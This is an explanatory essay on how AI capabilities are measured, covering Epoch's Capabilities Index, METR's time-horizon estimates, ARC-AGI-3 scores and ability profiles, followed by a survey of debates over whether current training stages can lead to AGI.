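Stopping too soon can also make reinforcement learning look weaker than it is. In the study of school problems, accuracy seemed to level off at 30 per cent, then rose to 41 per cent after another 2,000 steps. According to Data Phoenix's *Ai2's OLMo 3.1*, the Allen Institute trained *Olmo 3* for 21 more days, and the model's scores rose by more than 20 points on a test of following instructions and just over 5 on competition mathematics.

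### Scores since 2023

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. It estimates an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each test, so that the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where *α* sets how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests, provided other models link them. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch first gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, now gives it 166.

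The index has no natural unit, so the 16 points since GPT-5 need not represent the same improvement as 16 points earlier. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. For example, three models scoring 1, 2 and 3 seem to show steady progress. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the ranking but makes progress appear to speed up.

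*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines METR's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish such tasks in minutes. METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A later correction to the method lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent.

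A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most jobs. If a model succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, its odds on 4-hour tasks are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

By spring 2026 the models had reached the limit of what METR could measure. Its *February 2026 progress report* explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Longer tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could cost more than a million dollars.

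METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Some of these capabilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

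ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the fair figure for comparing models. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, so the 37-point gap comes from the surrounding software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the foundation's warning that even a perfect score doesn't prove AGI, because these closed puzzles follow fixed rules and the real world is much more open-ended.

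These trends show that the development process as a whole works, but not how much of the gain comes from its stages. Developers also used more computing power, improved the data and changed the network designs. To isolate one stage's contribution, researchers have to compare the checkpoints before and after it, as they did for *Olmo 3*'s extra training.

### Which abilities lag

A rising index can hide large differences between abilities. GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch's overall index, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It scores a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. An index also can't reveal a weakness that none of its tests covers.

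Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains give a fuller profile. Each is worth 10 points:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
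| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The total score rose from 27 to 57, and mathematics and reasoning accounted for 13 of the 30 extra points. Long-term storage did not improve, which fits with continual learning still being unsolved. Later models probably score higher in several domains, so the table is a better guide to where progress came easily than to what models can do now.

Some lagging abilities may be hard to see because few tests exist for them. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They propose comparing a system's score in each of their ten faculties with the range of human scores. They warn that a serious weakness in even one faculty would probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can. The profiles in their paper are hypothetical, so their method has not yet shown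 how a real model compares with people.

Reinforcement learning probably contributes to the unevenness, because it works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

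Ordinary work shows a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that then led its index. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. This is one blogger's judgement, though he adds that most of the feedback he has seen is negative.

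### Does this route lead to AGI?

Yann LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a good internal model of the physical world for predicting the results of actions. He wants machines to learn such a model largely from video and other sensory data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against any claim that today's models can't cope with unfamiliar problems, but the failures in office work support the complaint about reliability. Neither proposal rules out building in stages. If either man is right, the current sequence of stages lacks an essential component. Developers might be able to add it, or they might have to design the whole system around it.

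An unnamed AI researcher challenges the sequence itself more directly. According to a one-sentence summary in Backlist's *AI training is stuck in a Frankenstein multi-stage local minimum*, the researcher claims that continual interaction and causal training should replace pretraining, post-training, reinforcement learning and tool scaffolding. A local minimum is a place where every small change makes things worse, although something better exists further away. Developers could be in this position if they keep improving each stage when a different kind of training would eventually do better.

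*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) proposes a possible mechanism. Learning to predict human text gives a model a useful starting point, but may also commit it to ways of reasoning that later reinforcement learning can't undo. The paper cites AlphaZero as a precedent because it learned without human games, unlike the earlier AlphaGo. This is suggestive, but a board game has exact rules, a clear result and unlimited practice, and most human work has none of these. A convincing test would compare the broad abilities of models pretrained on text with those of models pretrained on rewards, using the same amount of computing for each.

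Richard Sutton objects to having a separate learning phase. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. This describes animals well, but today's method of training in a separate phase may still produce a machine that then learns continually.

Other researchers think the current approach is close to producing AGI or something beyond it. After METR's report on Anthropic, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that AI systems would probably begin to improve themselves explosively in 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence, taken at face value, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports both views, but adds that most people in AI safety still expect the gravest dangers to be years away,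 not months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than even chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* answers such forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Real work there is messier than the tests, and models complete much shorter tasks than METR's trend would suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's models could handle internally at an 80 per cent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is some of the best evidence about real work, but the staff chose which tasks to delegate. If they gave better models harder or vaguer work, the measured task length could grow slowly even while the models improved quickly.
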